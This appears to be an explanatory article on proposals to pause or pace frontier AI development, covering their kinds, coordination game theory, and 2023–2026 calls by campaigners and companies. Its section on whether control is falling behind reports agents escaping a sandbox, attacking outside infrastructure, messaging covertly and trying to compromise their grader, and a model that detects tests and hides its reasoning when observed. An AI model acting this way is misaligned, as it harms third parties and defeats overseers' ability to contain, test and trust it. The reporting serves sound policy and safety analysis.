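# Calls for a pause in frontier AI development, and why some people would stop using AI only if one were enacted

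## What would a pause stop, and what would it leave running?

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to some defined part of the work of building frontier models, either for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Public calls for a pause date mainly from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Researchers, campaigners and company heads have since used the word "pause" for many different proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, and reports that they could not agree on what they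 meant by "pause". Much of the disagreement is about which stage of a model's development or use would stop.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, then pretrain the model on it. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* that pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

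The usual measure of that effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the hardware for GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. If, for illustration, each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few organisations can assemble that much hardware, so a limit on compute has the most effect at the pretraining stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about access to training data.

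Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic check scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The company tests the result, sometimes with outside auditors, and its own staff often start using the model well before customers can. The company later releases the model to the public through a chatbot, a paid connection for other companies' software or, with some models, publication of the weights. From then on, most of the computation is inference, or running the trained model to answer requests. Ordinary inference does not change the weights. These stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

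Internal use deserves particular attention because staff use new models to help build the next ones. In the full version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process was starting to happen across the industry, and gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down. A rule that covered only public release would not stop the loop, because a developer could still use its best unreleased model internally.

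The line between training and use is also less clear than it was in 2023. Companies now get better answers from a model by letting it compute longer before it replies. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift undermines rules that treat the scale of pretraining as the main bottleneck. Developers can also wrap an old model in software that lets it browse the web or carry out long tasks. Freezing the weights would therefore remove one source of progress, probably the largest over a period of years, but longer computation and better software would still bring some improvement.

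### Slowdowns, halts and bans

The mildest proposals are for a slowdown, also called pacing, which would deliberately slow development without halting it. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

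Slowdowns can apply to different stages of development. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a schedule for releases in which every developer first accepts a delay of two weeks, then lengthens the minimum gap between its frontier releases by two weeks each time, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. This is attractive because anyone can check a release date, but training and internal use would continue throughout, so the public might fall further behind the frontier without the frontier itself moving much more slowly. Amodei's later proposals for legislation would apply earlier in the process. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, they would require a risk assessment before training or internal deployment begins and let regulators block either. To slow recursive self-improvement,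 he has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a stronger one, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The 2023 letter is the standard example of a fixed-term halt. It would have temporarily stopped the training of models stronger than GPT-4, while research on smaller models and the use of GPT-4 itself could continue. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, nobody was willing to defend a plain six-month halt, partly because most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. In that case, the halt might have stopped nothing.

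The halts that companies imposed on themselves in 2026 were even narrower. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI once suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks, only on models intended for deployment, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to IANS, the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November postponed the next model's training from November to January, delayed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one model. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two new models three weeks earlier. Amodei added that the company would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

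Other proposals would pause development only when a model reaches some threshold of capability or danger, and only until the developer can show that its safeguards are adequate. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they could monitor their models better. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI took up the principle in a blog post a week later, but with a series of thresholds instead of a single ceiling.

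A threshold needs a measure, and Pachocki's main candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in a fixed test set. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones, and he does not propose that range as the ceiling. Exame points out that developers use different data, so their figures are not directly comparable, and that work done after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its measured perplexity. Pachocki wants to combine several measures because a ceiling on perplexity alone would limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

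*AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, sets out two options for a freeze at the present frontier. The freeze could hold each company at its own current level, which would keep the laggards behind, or it could let them catch up with the leader and go no further, which would erase the leader's advantage.

The most far-reaching kind of pause is an open-ended ban. PauseAI uses "pause" to mean an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than people. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes something similar among its meanings of "slowing down": halting categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean permanently. Such a ban has to widen over time because training methods become more efficient and chips improve. A compute limit that stops a dangerous model this year may permit an equally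 dangerous one in ten years. Astral Codex Ten describes an eventual point at which an ordinary laptop would be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments must either restrict computing in general or accept that the ban has failed. A six-month halt can ignore research, but a ban meant to last for decades has to cover it unless its supporters are content to keep lowering the compute limit.

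| Kind of proposal | Training of stronger models | Research | New releases | Models already available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Continues, later or with more checks | Continues | Later or further apart | Remain in use |
| Fixed-term halt | Stops above a limit until a date | Mostly continues | Weaker models, and strong ones trained earlier | Remain in use |
| Threshold-triggered halt | Continues up to the threshold, then stops | Continues, with emphasis on safety | Allowed below the threshold | Remain in use |
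| Open-ended ban | Stops above a limit until conditions are met, perhaps permanently | Restricted in the stricter versions | None above the limit | Remain in use in most versions |

Most proposals would halt the training of stronger models and leave existing ones in use. This is covered in the last column, the one people outside the debate are most likely to get wrong. Participants in the 2023 debate roughly agreed only that governments would ban models above some level, for instance those with more training compute than GPT-4, while smaller models and new applications carried on, perhaps under a regulator. David Manheim, one of the participants, was surprised, though, to find a sizeable group that wanted to go back to before GPT-4. Under the usual proposals, somebody who uses a chatbot at work could still use it when a pause began, but wouldn't get its successor.

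### Why it matters whether others stop too

Most advocates want a coordinated pause, which all the leading developers, or the states that host them, would enter together. Far fewer defend a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops while its rivals continue. This is because developers and states face a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party separately leave all of them worse off. PauseAI argues that the problem arises because neglecting safety harms the whole world, while the gains from speed stay local.

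In the two tables, developers A and B each choose whether to race or pause. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units where more is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated than if all defected.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
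|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races, and B does the same for the same reason, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by pausing. More trust would not help. If B pauses with probability *p*, A gets 3*p* on average by pausing and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, by racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 even if A is certain that B will keep its word. Pausing becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

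Lowering one payoff, the reward for racing alone, from 4 to 2 produces an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pausing is still worth 3*p*, but racing is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least one half. At 40 per cent confidence A should race (1.4 against 1.2 for pausing), and at 60 per cent it should pause (1.8 against 1.6 for racing). Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Reliable information about what the other side is doing can move them from mutual racing to mutual pausing, the better outcome, without any penalty.

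Which table is closer to the truth depends a good deal on how dangerous the technology is. Grace shows this with a model in which a player loses 1 unit by building and a lone builder takes 10 from its rival, but any building may destroy everything, in which case everyone loses 10. At a 50 per cent chance of destruction, building alone is worth −1 on average, and the best policy is to do whatever the other player does. More generally, if *d* is the chance of destruction, her payoffs make building alone worth 9 − 20*d*, compared with 0 if both abstain, so abstaining alongside a rival who abstains is better once *d* passes 45 per cent. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and abstaining is worth −10, so abstaining is better only above 90 per cent. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma below 45 per cent and an assurance game between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90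 per cent, nobody who understood the odds would build.

Grace says she made up the parameters, so the percentages mean little in themselves. Even within the assurance range, a player may need to be very confident that the other will abstain. At her 50 per cent risk, it should abstain only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. The more general point is that two developers can face the same facts and still be playing different games, because one of them thinks the danger is slight. An agreement between them has to satisfy the more optimistic one, which may still see racing alone as the best outcome.

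Both tables also assume that a joint pause beats a joint race, which some people reject. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first would no longer apply if every relevant party joined a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause in that case. If he would not, the obstacle is disagreement about the value of a pause, which better coordination would not resolve.

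Instead of companies, A and B in the tables could be two states deciding whether to restrict their own industries, or two people deciding whether to give up a chatbot they both find useful. In each case, one can ask what a party loses by stopping alone, and how sure it must be that the other will stop too for stopping to be worthwhile.

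## Who has asked for a pause or slowdown, and what did they ask for?

Most of the people who first asked publicly for a pause worked outside the leading AI companies. By 2026, employees, chief scientists and chief executives at those companies were publishing proposals too. The executives asked for milder measures than the campaigners did, and several executives do not want a pause.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

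In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter included no test for ending the pause, so a developer could have resumed training after six months even if the protocols were unfinished.

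The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Six months later, the Guardian (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 30,000, but no developer had halted. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the paper that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

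Signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting the six-month halt. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), interviewed a sample of the early expert signatories for *Why They're Worried*. Most agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and many had concerns other than human extinction. They shared a belief that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI at an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous speed. Most did not blame the developers personally, and they hoped the letter would give developers a way out of the race. The paper was coursework and was not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees approved the accounts of their views. It is decent evidence about why some experts signed, but provides little information about the other 30,000 signatories.

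Two months after the letter, *Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grew each year. The three did not want to prevent superintelligence, because they thought that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, returned to the idea of a limit in November 2026.

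In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter text, which dropped the fixed term. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the preamble described as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition was not to be lifted until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. *AISN 65*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reported over 50,000 signatories. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

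The text was easier to sign than the 2023 letter, but vaguer. Anyone could check whether the 2023 letter's six months had passed, but the signatories of the new text did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, how to measure public support, or at what point a company training a somewhat stronger chatbot would start "developing superintelligence". A company could therefore continue with its next model and claim to be complying. To put the prohibition into law, a government would first have to choose a threshold, which the 2023 debaters had been unable to settle.

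### What the companies' own people asked for

Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The call came in *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, wanted an international agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models so that the world had time to adjust. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that this would be difficult because several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree.

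Some researchers suspected a commercial motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before its warning. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". The timing is a reason to discount Anthropic's forecasts somewhat. It has less bearing on whether a mechanism for pausing would be useful, since a warning can be correct even if the company profits from it.

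The next call was *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement signed by staff from across the industry and published on 28 July 2026. Its only request is that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories say that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a collective slowdown do not yet exist. Granting the request would not stop any work, so the statement has no end date or exit condition.

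A copy of the list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described the statement on his blog. The names near the top include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

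Many signatories meant different things by the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly because it would make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went furthest, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

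Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads the statement as a request to prepare mechanisms for later. He takes it as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are frightened by that. The statement itself includes the expectation, but the fear is less certain, because comments like Sawyer's suggest that some people signed as a precaution.

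The request for tools matters because, in the assurance game described earlier, a developer will pause only if it is confident enough that others will too. Schulman's point about common knowledge fits that game well. A developer that privately favours slowing down gains little from that opinion if it thinks its rivals disagree. More than a thousand signatures from rival companies give it some evidence of their views, but don't show what those companies' boards or governments would do.

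### September 2026: a plan for pacing and a bill for a ban

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, turned the employees' phrase into a plan. He had not supported the 2023 letter because he thought the value of a pause depended on what people did with the extra time, and the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 could act on their own, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, so researchers now had dangerous behaviour to study. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend).

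His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
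3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed the plan and that Musk did not mention any specific policy. By early November, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing more advanced models. This does not contradict Amodei's essay, since pacing as he defines it allows releases, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether anyone has slowed down. The evaluators were supposed to help with that. The blogger thezvi credits both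 companies with letting them in but says they have less access than an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter proposal in Congress the same month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises it as a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. The ban is stricter than the October 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once both conditions held. The pause is closer to the 2023 letter, but it would last until Congress passed a law rather than for a fixed period. The bill could make the United States pause alone unless other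 countries passed something similar.

### 30 November 2026

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. Amodei's second essay, in which he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", is nevertheless mostly about an American law that would let a regulator stop a company from training a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

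1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess its alignment, monitoring and security every time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before a release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
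3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier company, on a model similar to banking supervision.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable new model could not help to advance later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
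5. **Pacing the frontier.** Instead of capping computing power, the law would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures.

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes the CEO comparing the 60- to 90-day wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, and each new model must then wait 60 days before helping with its successor. If nothing useful happened during the wait, the cycle would grow to 180 days. If AI later cut the 120 days to 10, the cycle with the wait would be 70 days, so the company would produce about five generations a year instead of 36. The rule would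 slow very fast development much more than slow development, which is presumably the purpose.

The effect would be smaller than that, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by advancing in small steps, unless the agency measured their cumulative effect. The wait also would not limit how much more capable each model could be than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objected in Common Dreams that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from its present rate. His objection is plausible up to a point, since even a company that produced only five generations a year might be moving faster than it does today.

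The fifth principle comes close to what the previous section called a threshold-triggered halt. A company whose safety work fell behind would have to stop training stronger models until it caught up, and if every company fell behind, that training would stop across the American frontier. Amodei does not call this a pause. He rejects a general halt that would apply even to a developer able to show that its next model was safe. Anthropic's June call is consistent with his position if the company wanted the ability to pause but did not want to use it yet, which is also how Wildeford described the people who signed in July.

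Amodei also wants a federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. To keep China from catching up, he would combine the rules with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres and stronger protection of model weights. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of the measures he proposes, including a delay to its next training run. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law.

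In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would apply these limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second is that developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing, as measured by perplexity and other evaluations.

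Altman and Brockman make a stronger case than Amodei's essay does for limiting how far AI exceeds people. Amodei treats danger as a problem that careful work can make very small, which would leave no reason to hold back a model that had passed every test. Altman and Brockman accept, at least in principle, that a safe model might still need to be held back because it was too far ahead of the people meant to control it. They add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. In the same text, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

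The proposal has few practical details. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it, and that they give governments no specific role. Pachocki had also left the first limit open, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, although he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" in the post on X that NDTV Profit reproduced. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The two companies therefore agree fairly closely on thresholds and disagree mainly about who should enforce them. OpenAI wants standards shared among developers, while Amodei wants a law.

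Amodei's essay drew criticism from people who wanted much more. Casar responded by promoting his bill. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a future model could do, so case-by-case review might give dangerous work official approval to continue. This objection applies equally to OpenAI's thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but did not trust Anthropic. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could answer him by backing a bill that contains the five principles, and Amodei has promised to make that one of his priorities.

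### Who refuses, and what the public thinks

Other people reject the proposals because they see no need to slow down or suspect the motives of those proposing it. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, meaning that it was using talk of danger to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Amodei's proposal partly addresses that charge by exempting companies below the frontier, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still face costs that established companies could bear more easily.

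Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out a different aim in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta intended to give everyone a personal version. His main worry was that a few organisations would control superintelligence centrally and use it to replace people's work. Someone with that worry might see a limit that the leading companies agree among themselves as part of the danger.

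American polls from 2025 show more support for caution than Congress has acted on, but the answers depend a lot on the question. In April and May, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty per cent were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

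The Gallup result is good evidence that people would accept a slowdown for the sake of rules, though the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its figure combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban. Pew did not ask about policy. None of the three organisations asked whether the United States should stop if China continued, which is when support would matter most. All three polls predate the incidents and proposals of 2026.

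| Call | What it would halt | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing until countries and companies agree; then a temporary pause or slowdown in frontier development | Terms left to negotiation |
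| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing; it is a request for tools | No restriction to end |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capability would advance more slowly | No fixed end |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligent AI permanently, and advanced AI development for a time | Comprehensive federal regulation, for the temporary pause only |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Development past a common ceiling | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
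| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger new model to advance its successors, for 60 to 90 days; any model whose safety falls short | Expiry of the wait, or matching improvements in safety |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past each capability threshold | Proof of sufficient safeguards, with limits that can rise |

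## What is the case for a coordinated pause?

The main case for a coordinated pause is an argument about time. Its supporters think developers need longer to make powerful AI safe than they will take while they are racing each other. The argument has five steps:

1. Frontier AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control it.
2. Some of the failures that could follow would be permanent.
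3. The work that would prevent those failures takes calendar time, even with AI's help.
4. A coordinated pause would provide that time.
5. The reduction in risk would be worth more than the delay would cost.

If all five hold, the developers should pause together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends a version of this argument. He says people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy or disempower humanity. In his view, someone who admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuses to slow down, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary. He supports "capability restraint", which covers slowing and steering development as well as stopping it, but he thinks a badly designed version could do more harm than good.

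Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in 2023. He saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within a few years, and thought nobody could prepare for it that quickly. Companies might need years just to protect their models from theft, and nobody knew when the breakthroughs that alignment required would come. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause AI development at once. Development would resume when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again, with the pauses perhaps lasting decades in total. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If anything, that interest gave him a reason to argue against a pause.

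### Is control falling behind?

Capability and control have no common unit, so nobody can measure the gap between them. Checking whether particular methods of oversight still work on newer models is easier. Two of the most important methods are testing how a model behaves and reading its chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

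Understanding has improved too. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Better models therefore give researchers more to learn from, but they also make some of the results harder to trust. This evidence reasonably supports the first step of the argument but falls well short of proving it.

The most concrete evidence for a pause comes from incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased research model. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and that hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading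 them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had been training models with access to the board for months and noticed only after the attack.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Holland & Knight call the Hugging Face break-in the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its model during a structured evaluation. Anthropic's dates suggest that similar incidents had already happened without outsiders knowing.

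These cases are strong evidence of poor oversight. Companies failed to contain their agents, and OpenAI failed for months to notice that its agents were communicating. The cases are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test and attacked systems that they connected with their score. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the published accounts do not suggest that the agents wanted power outside the test. Amodei worries about a later swarm with similar motives and more ability. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast may be right, but the July incident cannot confirm it. He assumes that capability will keep growing quickly while alignment and cyber-defence do not improve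 enough to compensate.

How long a pause would need to last also depends on why the incidents happened. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions two explanations, an uncontrollable technology or industry-wide negligence, and considers the choice between them irrelevant to his point that the danger has become real. A careless company could probably fix its sandboxes and monitoring in months. If the cause is how training shapes a model's goals, the fix requires research, and nobody knows how long that would take. The months of unnoticed messages point to negligence, at least in part, while the agents' willingness to attack unrelated targets suggests a problem with their training as well.

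### Failures that people could not undo

Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, which works only if enough people and institutions survive to make the corrections. An AI that had taken control from people would presumably stop them from correcting it. Theft, a more familiar danger, is also hard to reverse because a company can't recall copies of stolen weights. Karnofsky pointed out that thieves could go on making a stolen model more dangerous as they learned better ways to use it. Each stronger model a company trains before it can protect the weights therefore adds a risk the company can't later remove.

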